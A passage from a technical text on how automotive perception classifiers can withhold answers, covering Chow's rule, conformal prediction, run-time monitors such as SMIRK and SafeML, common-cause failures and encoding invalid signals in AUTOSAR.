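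Developers can reasonably leave out the invalid outputs if only one function receives the classifier's output, that function has a safe default, and nobody will analyse the invalid outputs. In that case, including them would only add another signal to test.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a classifier should withhold its answer. In the simplest version, every error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an invalid output costs *c*. If the most probable class has probability *p*ₘ, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*ₘ. Withholding the answer is cheaper when

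1 − *p*ₘ > *c*, which is the same as *p*ₘ < 1 − *c*.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form and lets *c* differ between inputs. With *c* = 0.1, the classifier answers only if *p*ₘ is at least 0.9. With two classes, *p*ₘ is never below 0.5, so an invalid output is never worthwhile if *c* is 0.5 or more.

When some errors are worse than others, the classifier must also calculate the expected loss for each class. It picks the class with the lowest expected loss, but reports "invalid" instead if that has a lower loss still. Suppose that a hazardous error has a loss of 100, a conservative error 1 and an invalid output 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the road is dry, the expected losses are 100(1 − *p*) for "dry", *p* for "not dry" and 0.5 for "invalid". "Not dry" has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.5, and "dry" has the lowest when 100(1 − *p*)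 < 0.5, or *p* > 0.995. Between these values, the classifier should report "invalid".

| Probability of a dry road | Cost of "dry" | Cost of "not dry" | Cost of "invalid" | Best output | Best output without "invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.5 | "not dry" | "not dry" |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | "invalid" | "not dry" |
| 0.992 | 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.5 | "invalid" | "dry" |
| 0.998 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.5 | "dry" | "dry" |

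Without an invalid output, the cost rule from the previous section would set a single threshold at 100/101, or about 0.990. Most invalid outputs therefore replace a "not dry" output. Invalid outputs replace a "dry" output, and so prevent hazardous errors, only between 0.990 and 0.995.

The calculation assumes that an invalid output has a loss of 0.5 on every road. This is plausible if the car responds by checking a camera, which takes the same effort in any weather. It is wrong if a chassis control responds with cautious settings, because these have a loss of 1 on a dry road and 0 on a wet one. The expected loss of "invalid" is then *p*, the same as for "not dry", so the rule gives no reason to prefer "invalid".

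Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, a strict requirement when the thresholds are 0.990 and 0.995. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities cannot be obtained in practice, and describes methods that choose two thresholds from measured error rates instead. The costs are also hard to set, since injuries and lost comfort have no common unit. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that engineers do not have to assign a cost to an invalid output. They can instead set a maximum expected error cost for the answers the classifier gives, or a minimum share of inputs it must answer. Either way, the best strategy has the same form as Chow's, which is to answer when the expected cost of the best class is below some threshold.

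Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, penalize some driver-monitoring errors more than others. Their network uses cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as low or high. The hazardous error is to output "low" when demand is high. A second learned component, the gate, estimates the probability that the network's answer is right. If that probability is too low, the system usually withholds the answer and triggers a safety intervention.

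| | Network always answers | Network with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of inputs answered) | 100% | 84% |
| High demand labelled "low" | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| High demand, answer withheld | 0% | 12.7% |
| High demand not recognised, total | 17.4% | 18.0% |

The gate turned most of the hazardous errors into invalid outputs, but the system recognised high demand no more often than before. The benefit therefore depends on what the intervention does for the driver. At the same coverage, the gate left fewer hazardous errors than withholding answers at random, which left 14.7%, or using a plain confidence threshold, which left 10.3%.

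These figures may not carry over to ordinary driving. The demand labels came from the test scenarios, and a program given only the scenario had almost the same balanced accuracy as the network (90.9% versus 91.0%). Thresholds chosen on validation data also drifted for some combinations of driver and scenario.

### Ambiguity and novelty

An input is ambiguous if it resembles more than one class, as slightly damp asphalt does. It is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, which might be true of a steel bridge deck. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) attributes ambiguity to overlapping classes and wrong labels, and novelty to rare inputs and to conditions that have changed since training. Training on new recordings of bridge decks can make them familiar to the classifier. Separating two classes that sound the same requires a better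 sensor or better features, because more recordings of damp asphalt will not help.

A prototype classifier can measure the two separately. Let *d*₁ be the distance from a sound to the nearest prototype, and *d*₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The relative distance

*r* = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

is close to 0 when both classes are about equally near, which indicates ambiguity. A large *d*₁ indicates novelty. In the earlier invented example, the "dry" prototype is at (4, 3) and the "not dry" prototype at (8, 7). Suppose that the classifier reports "invalid" if *r* is below 0.3 or *d*₁ is above 3:

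| Sound | Features | *d*₁ | *r* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dry asphalt | (5, 4) | 1.4 | 0.50 | "dry" |
| Wet asphalt | (8, 6.5) | 0.5 | 0.83 | "not dry" |
| Damp asphalt | (5.5, 4.5) | 2.1 | 0.25 | "invalid" (ambiguous) |
| Slippery surface missing from the training data | (0, 1) | 4.5 | 0.38 | "invalid" (novel) |

If it used only the relative distance *r*, the classifier would label the unfamiliar surface "dry". *r* falls toward 0 for sounds very far from both prototypes, but too slowly to be a good test for novelty. On the far side of the "dry" prototype, *r* drops below 0.3 only when a sound is more than 6.6 units from that prototype, although the two prototypes are only 5.7 units apart.

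Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014) tested such measures on five data sets in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*. The absolute distance alone did poorly on all five. Combining it with a measure of ambiguity gave the best results in nearly every case, though the relative distance often came close with a single threshold. The same team's follow-up, *Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification* (2015), reports results comparable to the theoretical optimum where that optimum is known.

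The team suspected that their data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous points. Developers of a vehicle function cannot assume this of the data their function will meet, so they should keep the check on absolute distance even though it performed poorly. They might also give each prototype its own threshold, because water, snow and leaves probably sound more varied than dry asphalt, and one distance limit is unlikely to suit both classes. The same researchers analyse this option in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015).

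Neither distance helps if an unfamiliar surface produces the same features as a familiar one. This may be true of wet roads, which are missing from Hariharan and colleagues' data.

### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Deep networks usually report a confidence value for each class, but this value can be high even for inputs far from the training data, so it is not a reliable way to detect novelty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

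Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate with distance, so the gap between any two classes' scores grows without limit unless the two scores change at the same rate.

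With two classes and a gap *g* between their scores, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Confidence depends only on this gap, so an input that resembles nothing in the training data can still receive a confidence near 100% and pass a confidence threshold. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the scores by 2, for example, only doubles the gap needed for the same confidence.

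Classifiers based on distance can avoid high confidence on inputs far from their training examples. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from those examples, the confidence on such inputs approaches an even split between the classes.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, or to microphone signals, whose range is also limited. Developers of a tyre-noise network therefore have to test how it reacts to a steel bridge deck, because they cannot infer this from the theorem.

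Developers can also change how the classifier is trained. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs and kept the error rate on the original task similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates far from the training data, and a developer could map this class to the invalid output. However, snow probably sounds much more like a wet road than random noise does, so good results on noise are only weak evidence that the method would work on snow.

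### Selective classification

A selective classifier answers only when a confidence measure exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, which is the share of inputs that get an answer, and, if the measure is reliable, the error rate among the remaining answers. Engineers can plot this error rate against coverage and choose a point on the curve.

A point chosen on a small sample may look better than it is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore added a statistical guarantee. Their algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate within a target. For each candidate threshold, it counts the *m* examples that the network answers and the *k* errors among them. It then solves

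Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*m*−*j*) = δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*,

for *b*, where δ is the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. The true error rate exceeds *b* with a probability of at most δ, so a threshold is acceptable if *b* is below the target. Because the search tries several thresholds, the algorithm divides δ among them. Even without this correction, a target of 1% with δ = 0.1% requires at least 688 answered examples without a single error.

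They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with δ = 0.1%:

| Target error rate | Coverage in the test | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| No target | 100% | 6.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network had to withhold roughly a fifth of its answers to cut its error rate from 6.5% to about 1%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with an ideal ordering in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. With that ordering, the network could have answered about 93.5% of the images without error. Its actual error rate at nearly the same coverage was 3.8%.

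They trace the gap to ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking of the answers by confidence, small samples and changes in the data. Calibration barely helps because it rarely changes the ranking. Combining several separately trained networks can improve it.

Like accuracy, an overall error rate can hide frequent errors on wet roads, so engineers should apply the guarantee to the hazardous errors separately.

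The guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the sample, as does the cap on hazardous errors in the previous section. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested what happens when conditions change. They trained groups of networks to detect cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and rejected detections on which the networks disagreed or had low confidence. They set the thresholds for rejection so that, with high probability, the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stayed within a limit.

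Thresholds chosen for nearby cars failed to meet the limit for distant ones in some tests, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed to meet it in rain. Some thresholds met the limit in the new condition but rejected most of the correct detections. A common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections did not get worse in rain, so it did not reveal the failure.

These results assume that every frame is independent, although consecutive frames show almost the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, the two public data sets they used, had enough recordings to confirm any limit. The failures in rain and at a distance are therefore evidence against reusing a threshold without testing it, but the data cannot show that any threshold is good enough.

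Their setup also shows why an invalid output has to be explicit. A rejected detection never reaches the software that plans the car's path, so if the detection was correct, the planner treats the space as though no other car were there. A message that there may be an object would at least let the planner slow down.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that are still plausible. It works with almost any classifier. For the prototype classifier, a version that treats each class separately has four steps:

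1. Set aside labelled recordings that played no part in training. These are the calibration recordings.
2. Measure the distance of each recording from the prototype of its true class. This is its nonconformity score, which is high for unusual members of the class.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate ε for each class, the share of cases in which the set may lack the true class.
4. For a new sound, try each class in turn. Measure the distance to its prototype and count the calibration recordings of that class, *k* out of *n*, with a score at least as high. Include the class if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) > ε.

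With 99 recordings of a class and ε = 5%, a sound is accepted as a possible member of the class if it is no more unusual than the fifth most unusual recording. If the sound does belong to the class and comes from the same conditions as the recordings, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the five most unusual 5% of the time.

Suppose that calibration produces a distance limit of 2.5 for "dry" and 4.0 for "not dry". The four sounds from the earlier table then give:

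| Sound | Distance to "dry" | Distance to "not dry" | Set | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dry asphalt | 1.4 | 4.2 | "dry" | "dry" |
| Wet asphalt | 5.3 | 0.5 | "not dry" | "not dry" |
| Damp asphalt | 2.1 | 3.5 | both classes | "invalid" (ambiguous) |
| Slippery surface missing from the training data | 4.5 | 10.0 | no class | "invalid" (novel) |

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret prediction sets with both classes as ambiguity and empty sets as novelty. This works when scores are distances, but it can fail with another common score, 1 minus the predicted probability of the class, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026). With two classes, these scores always add up to 1. If the limit is 0.5 or higher, at least one class always qualifies, so the set is never empty, however strange the input. If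 the limit is below 0.5, sets are empty when both probabilities are near 50%, which indicates ambiguity rather than novelty. Developers who want to detect novelty therefore need a score that can be high for both classes at once.

Calibrating each class separately is also useful when some errors are worse than others. A hazardous error occurs only when the road is not dry but the set contains just "dry", which means the set has omitted "not dry". Setting ε = 1% for "not dry" therefore keeps the hazardous error rate to at most 1% on average. The developers could allow 10% for "dry", since omitting that class only reduces performance.

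### Limits of the guarantee

The miss rate covers all outputs, including those that the receiving function never acts on. If one miss rate ε applies to both classes, a set with both is always right and an empty set is always wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive from this that the error rate among single-class answers is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-class answers.

Suppose that ε is 1%, 80% of the outputs are single classes and no set is empty. The error rate among the single-class answers is then 0.01/0.8 = 1.25%. If 20% are single classes, it is 5%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces more single-class answers at the same miss rate. Raising their share from 80% to 90% would lower their error rate from 1.25% to 1.1%.

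The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have collected, but they have only one. With 99 recordings and ε = 1%, the distance limit is the highest score in the sample, and the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. If the limit is still set at the highest score, a developer needs 299 recordings to be 95% sure that the true miss rate is no more than 1%, as in the procedure by Tong and colleagues.

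If the developers calibrate all classes together, a low average miss rate can hide a high miss rate for wet roads. The average then rises when wet roads become more common, as the hazardous error rate did with more snow in the earlier example. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows both weaknesses on medical images, where the guarantee did not hold for individual classes and failed when either the images or the class frequencies changed.

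Weather has the same effect on driving data. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) apply a related method, conformal risk control, to a camera-based object detector. The method sets the score above which the detector reports an object, so that the detector misses no more than 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog, and with a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed between 28% and 36% at night.

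Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within 20%, but the detector then raised between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night. The team is now developing a rule that starts from the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, but its guarantee for each condition is still at the planning stage.

Separate thresholds also require the car to detect which condition it is in, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. One could use the most cautious threshold in all conditions, but no emergency braking system could act on 117 false alarms per image. This detector cannot practically meet even a 20% miss limit at night, so the vehicle function would need another sensor or have to treat the camera's output as invalid after dark.

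## Run-time checks on the classifier's output

A classifier can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, so engineers often add a separate run-time monitor. The monitor checks during driving whether an output is trustworthy and, if it is not, replaces the class with an invalid output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) sorts monitors outside the model by what they examine: the input, values inside the network, or the final output. A monitor can also use data that the classifier never receives, such as the outside temperature or the windscreen wiper setting.

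### What to score a monitor on

A monitor that rejects every output lets no error through, so the number of errors it catches is not enough to judge it. Developers also need to know how many correct outputs the vehicle loses and how many errors remain. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, define these quantities for a "safety wrapper", a component that surrounds a classifier and omits suspect predictions. If the classifier is wrong with probability ε, and the wrapper omits wrong predictions with probability φₘ, the remaining error is

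ε_w = ε − φₘ.

The wrapper also omits some correct predictions, and the probability of this, φ_c, should be as low as possible. For a vehicle function, ε should include only hazardous errors. A monitor that mainly catches wrong "not dry" outputs would reduce the overall error rate of a tyre-noise classifier without making the car safer.

Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, tested several monitors on records of network attacks, control-system failures and software errors. They left some kinds of attack or failure out of the training data so that these would be unknown in the test. One monitor used a small second classifier to separate known from unknown inputs. Another rejected outputs with a low class probability, and a third rejected an output if either check failed. Three of the results for a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, were as follows,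 in percent of all inputs:

| Data and monitor | Errors before | Errors caught | Correct outputs lost | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-system failures, input check | 12.57 | 12.45 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Network attacks, both checks | 12.33 | 10.08 | 14.37 | 2.25 |
| Software errors, both checks | 6.34 | 4.70 | 11.74 | 1.64 |

On the network attacks, the monitor rejected four fifths of the classifier's errors, but it rejected even more correct outputs. The errors it missed amount to 2.25% of all inputs, or 3.0% of the answers the classifier still gave. Developers should state which of these two rates they are reporting.

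The result in the first row is probably near-perfect because recognising unknown inputs was nearly the same task as recognising errors. Unknown failures made up about 12% of that test data, almost exactly the classifier's error rate. The input check was a decision tree, which learns from labelled examples of both known and unknown inputs, so the result probably does not carry over to failures that nobody has recorded.

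The same study shows why one threshold does not suit every classifier. Rejecting every output with a class probability below 0.8 omitted 0.12% of the random forest's outputs on the network attacks and barely changed its error rate. The same rule omitted 62% of the outputs from logistic regression, a simpler classifier. Zoppi and colleagues got more even results by setting each classifier's threshold to reject about 15% of its outputs on validation data.

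### SMIRK: rejecting unfamiliar images

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one with a confidence above 0.448, a monitor checks the image before the car brakes.

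The main part of the monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It takes the part of the image around the detected pedestrian, compresses it by about 97% and reconstructs it. The monitor then calculates the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The autoencoder should be less accurate on images unlike those it was trained on, so the monitor rejects any image with a difference above 0.004. A set of programmed rules also rejects physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.

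The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background outweighed the object and the differences were too small to be useful. They also switched off the autoencoder check for objects within 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders.

After a rejection, SMIRK does not brake and the driver keeps control. Borg and colleagues count this as safe because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract needless emergency braking. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver. It is also weaker under SMIRK's own operating conditions, which exclude other traffic, because needless braking would most endanger a car following behind.

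An independent team tested the detector and the monitor on images that the developers had not used. Within 80 metres, the results were:

| 158,066 images | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person, and SMIRK needed this check to meet its limit on false detections. But the check also discarded 2,762 correct detections, nine for every false one it removed. All of these correct detections were of pedestrians within 50 metres of the car. The share of pedestrians missed within that range rose from about 0.2% to 3%, still within the 7% that the requirements allowed.

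The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying than the total, because 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections showed a male construction worker. The training images contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothing probably made him unfamiliar. The detector still recognised him, but the monitor discarded these correct detections.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, whatever later images show. If the monitor wrongly rejects the worker at 45 metres, SMIRK will not brake for him at 20 metres either. The simulated drives did not reveal this problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, though it still hit the two who started only 15 and 20 metres ahead. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes.

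### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The construction worker illustrates an argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). A monitor that perfectly detects unfamiliar inputs will discard the classifier's correct answers about them and accept its wrong answers about familiar inputs. Developers should therefore test whether a monitor rejects wrong outputs. They can identify wrong outputs from labelled data, but whether an input counts as unfamiliar is often a matter of opinion.

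To illustrate this, they brightened the test images of an image classifier step by step. It labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose that a monitor recognises every brightened image and never rejects an original, and that the test contains equal numbers of both:

| Brightness factor | Share of all errors caught | Correct outputs lost per 100 brightened images | Errors remaining per 100 original images |
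|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 80 | 6 |
| 3 | 88% | 55 | 6 |
| 4 | 91% | 38 | 6 |

This monitor detects unfamiliar images perfectly in every row. At a factor of 2, however, four in five of its rejections discard a correct answer. The monitor also accepts all familiar images, so the six errors in every 100 original images remain in every row.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors on two types of network and 27 sets of images with new classes, altered image quality or deliberate manipulation. They concluded that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. Removing misclassified images from the monitors' training data also improved the monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, also evaluates monitors by how well they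 catch the classifier's errors.

One argument for rejecting unfamiliar input is that developers know which outputs are wrong only for the situations in their labelled data. If a tyre-noise classifier happens to be right on the first few steel bridge decks it encounters, its developers still have no measured error rate for bridge decks. This justifies a check that rejects unfamiliar input even if most of the outputs would be correct, but the developers should still count the correct outputs it rejects.

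Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a team that includes Guérin, treat the two kinds of check as complementary. Their example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Three monitors check each image in turn:

| What the monitor checks | Data it uses | When it rejects the image |
|---|---|---|
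| Operating conditions | Position and attitude of the aircraft | A value is outside the planned approach, such as a roll angle above 10° |
| Unfamiliar input | Brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image | A value is among the most extreme in the training images, for example the outermost 1% |
| Signs of a wrong output | Values from the network's last layer before the output | The values are outside the ranges that correct detections produced |

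The first monitor consists of fixed rules, which engineers can verify like other software. The second would reject 3.9% of familiar images if each of its four limits independently excluded 1% of them. The third checks how the network processed the image, so it can also catch errors on familiar images.

The team counts how many wrong results each of the three monitors rejects, how many it accepts, and how many correct results it rejects. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data, plus 33,180 copies with blur, fog, noise or changed brightness. These changes do not alter the aircraft's recorded position, so the first monitor cannot detect them.

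*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), from another aviation project, proposes rejecting an image if the internal features that the network normally relies on for its answer are absent. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating those features, and a check on the input or on the confidence would miss it.

### SafeML: statistical distance from the training data

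The SafeML method compares the distribution of inputs during operation with that of the training data. For a tyre-noise classifier, it could collect the last 100 values of a feature and compare them with the values in the training recordings of the predicted class. One suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to move the values of one distribution to obtain the other. If the recent values are distributed like the training values but shifted up by 0.3, the distance is 0.3. Collecting more values makes the comparison more reliable but slower, since 100 values take ten seconds at ten values per second.

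Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied the method to single images of traffic signs. Their simulated vehicles drive in a platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at a set distance. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and SafeML checks each reading in three steps:

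1. It calculates the Wasserstein distance between the image and the training images of the predicted class, separately for red, green and blue.
2. It draws random samples and counts how often their distance from the training images is at least as large. This share is the p-value.
3. It flags the reading as unreliable if the p-value for any of the three colours is 0.01 or lower.

A Bayesian network, a model that calculates probabilities from linked pieces of evidence, combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. It assigns a probability to each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle falls back to a degraded form of adaptive cruise control.

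Without SafeML, the Bayesian network rated "fully safe" as the most likely state, at 42%, for some misread signs as well as correctly read ones. With SafeML, the fallback state was the most likely in all eight flagged cases, at 42% or 54%, even when speed and distance readings were normal. Two of the eight signs had been read correctly, but the authors consider these false alarms harmless because they only make the vehicle more cautious.

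SafeML did not flag the other two samples. The article presents them as misclassified, although its table lists the same predicted and true class for both. In one case, the vehicle was driving at 40 km/h with a recognised limit of 70, and the Bayesian network rated "fully safe" as the most likely state. In the other, it was driving at 90 km/h with a recognised limit of 60, and "elevated risk" was the most likely state because of the speed. The fallback state had a probability of only 4% in both cases. If SafeML misses a misread sign, the other evidence cannot make up for it, because speed and distance contain no information about what is on the sign.

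Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge occasional misses, but ten selected samples are too few to estimate how often they occur. Misses can also be expected because this version of the method compares how often each brightness value occurs in an image, without regard to where. The misread sign in the article was dark and low in contrast, which changes these frequencies considerably. A "30" and an "80" in good light, however, have nearly the same colours, so confusing them would barely change the distance.

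### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed uncertainty wrappers, which estimate how likely an output is to be wrong in the current situation. A wrapper uses a decision tree to group situations by measured conditions that affect input quality, such as rain, darkness or speed, and does not need access to the classifier's internal values. For each group, developers count the classifier's errors on labelled data and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.

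Suppose a tyre-noise classifier made no errors in 300 independent recordings in light rain and none in 30 in heavy rain. With 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 1.0% in light rain and 9.5% in heavy rain. If the receiving function tolerates an error rate of up to 2%, the wrapper accepts outputs in light rain and rejects them in heavy rain, because 30 error-free recordings are too few to show that the rate is within 2%.

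A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the vehicle is outside the conditions the developers designed the classifier for. For example, it might use satellite positioning to recognise that the vehicle is in a country where nobody recorded training data. If this probability is 5% and the error limit is 1.0%, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%, and the wrapper rejects the output.

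These estimates are easier to justify than a network's own confidence because they come from counted errors. However, every output in a group has the same estimate, so a strange sound in light rain gets the same 1.0% as an ordinary one. The wrapper therefore does not replace a check on the sound itself.

### Programmed rules before and after the classifier

A plausibility rule compares the classifier's output with other information. If the classifier reports "dry" when the wipers have run at full speed for a minute, a rule can replace the output with "invalid". Engineers can explain and test this one-minute threshold more easily than a limit on reconstruction error. Other rules compare successive outputs and reject an object that suddenly changes size or disappears for one frame. A watchdog timer rejects an answer that arrives unusually early or late, but Zoppi and colleagues expect it to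 catch only a small share of errors.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018 to put programmed rules and a learned classifier in series. The rules decide the clear cases, and only the remaining cases reach the classifier. In the wiper example, the rule would output "not dry" without running the classifier. Because this rule assigns a class, it needs stronger evidence than a plausibility rule, which does not. The rule would also output "not dry" when the driver uses the wipers to clean the windscreen, but for chassis control this would be only a conservative error.

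The series design reduces errors only if the rules correctly decide cases that the classifier would get wrong. Suppose the classifier labels 2% of wet roads "dry", and the rules correctly decide 60% of wet roads. If the classifier's errors are spread evenly, the rules prevent 60% of them and the rate falls to 0.8%. But the rules decide the clear cases, which the classifier would probably have got right anyway. If all its errors are among the other 40%, the rate stays at 2%. Developers can measure the reduction by running the classifier on the cases that the rules decide. Even if the error rate doesn't fall, the design lets engineers verify the rules for the clear cases with ordinary software methods.

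### When the monitor and the classifier fail together

The example of two temperature sensors in the ISO 26262 vocabulary shows the main weakness of such checks. If both sensors drift in the same way, comparing them does not reveal the drift. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes both the function and its check fail.

A classifier and its monitor can fail together for several reasons. If both use the same microphone and feature-extraction software, neither will detect a wet road whose features match those of a dry one. A monitor that examines a network's internal values cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones if the network maps both to the same values. Labelling mistakes can also affect both the classifier and the monitor. If the training recordings include damp roads labelled "dry", a monitor trained on them will treat such roads as familiar dry ones and accept the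 classifier's error.

An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose that a classifier makes hazardous errors on 2% of wet roads, with two causes:

| Cause | Hazardous errors | Caught by the monitor | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the microphone | 1.5% | 99% | 0.015% |
| A wet surface that sounds like dry asphalt | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Both together | 2.0% | 74% | 0.515% |

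If the developers test the monitor only with dirty microphones, they will measure a catch rate of 99% and expect a remaining error of 0.02%, but the actual error is about 26 times as high. Sena Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because its catch rate can differ between threats. Such tests often use noise and blur because developers can easily add them to existing data, but these are also among the easier problems to detect.

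Adding classifiers can recover some of the correct outputs that a single monitor would discard. Zoppi and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The system can run classifiers one at a time until one gives a trustworthy answer, or it can run several in parallel and have a separate component decide whether to accept the result. Both designs take more computing time, and classifiers that use the same sensor are likely to share many errors, as Gottschalk and colleagues found for image networks.

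A monitor is more likely to catch the classifier's errors if it uses a different source of information. A rain sensor on the windscreen does not depend on road noise, and an aircraft's position data do not depend on its camera. But these sources also miss some conditions. The rain sensor detects no water when the rain has stopped but the road is still wet, and position data do not show fog. Developers may therefore need several monitors, each of which discards some correct outputs. If three monitors each reject 3% of correct outputs independently, the vehicle loses almost 9% of them.

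## Sending the invalid signal and acting on it

When a monitor rejects a classifier's output, the car becomes safer only if the receiving function is notified and responds. A tyre-noise classifier may run on one control unit and the chassis control on another. The classifier's software writes its output to a variable, and communication software packs it into a message and sends it over the vehicle network. Communication software on the other control unit then unpacks the message for the chassis control. A design mistake at any of these steps can cause the chassis control to receive "dry" instead of "invalid".

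### Three encodings

Suppose the output has two bits, which can hold four values. Two stand for the classes, and the developers can reserve a third for "invalid". They could also add a separate status field next to the class. Or the sender could stop transmitting, and the receiver would detect the silence with a timer.

| Encoding | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved value, such as 0 for "invalid", 1 for "not dry" and 2 for "dry" | The message contains no class that a receiver could use by mistake | Little room to report a reason |
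| Separate status field | Can distinguish an ambiguous sound from a novel one or a broken microphone | A receiver can read the class and ignore the status |
| Silence | Also covers a crashed sender or a cut cable | The receiver uses the old class until the timer expires, and cannot tell the causes apart |

A reserved value is the best choice for most functions, with a timer as a backup because a crashed sender cannot send one. Developers who also want to send the reason an output is invalid can add a status field, but they should still overwrite the class with the reserved value.

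Stopping the classifier also doesn't necessarily stop its messages, because communication software that sends a message at regular intervals uses the last value it received from the application. If the classifier hangs after writing "dry", the network may go on delivering "dry" every 20 milliseconds.

### Invalid values in AUTOSAR

Many control units use AUTOSAR, the car industry's common software architecture. Release R25-11 of AUTOSAR's *Specification of Communication* (2025) defines the module that packs and unpacks signals. Developers configure a reserved value that marks a signal as invalid, and the module sends this value when the application invalidates the signal. Depending on the settings, the module sends it immediately or with the next regular message.

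At the receiver, developers choose between two actions:

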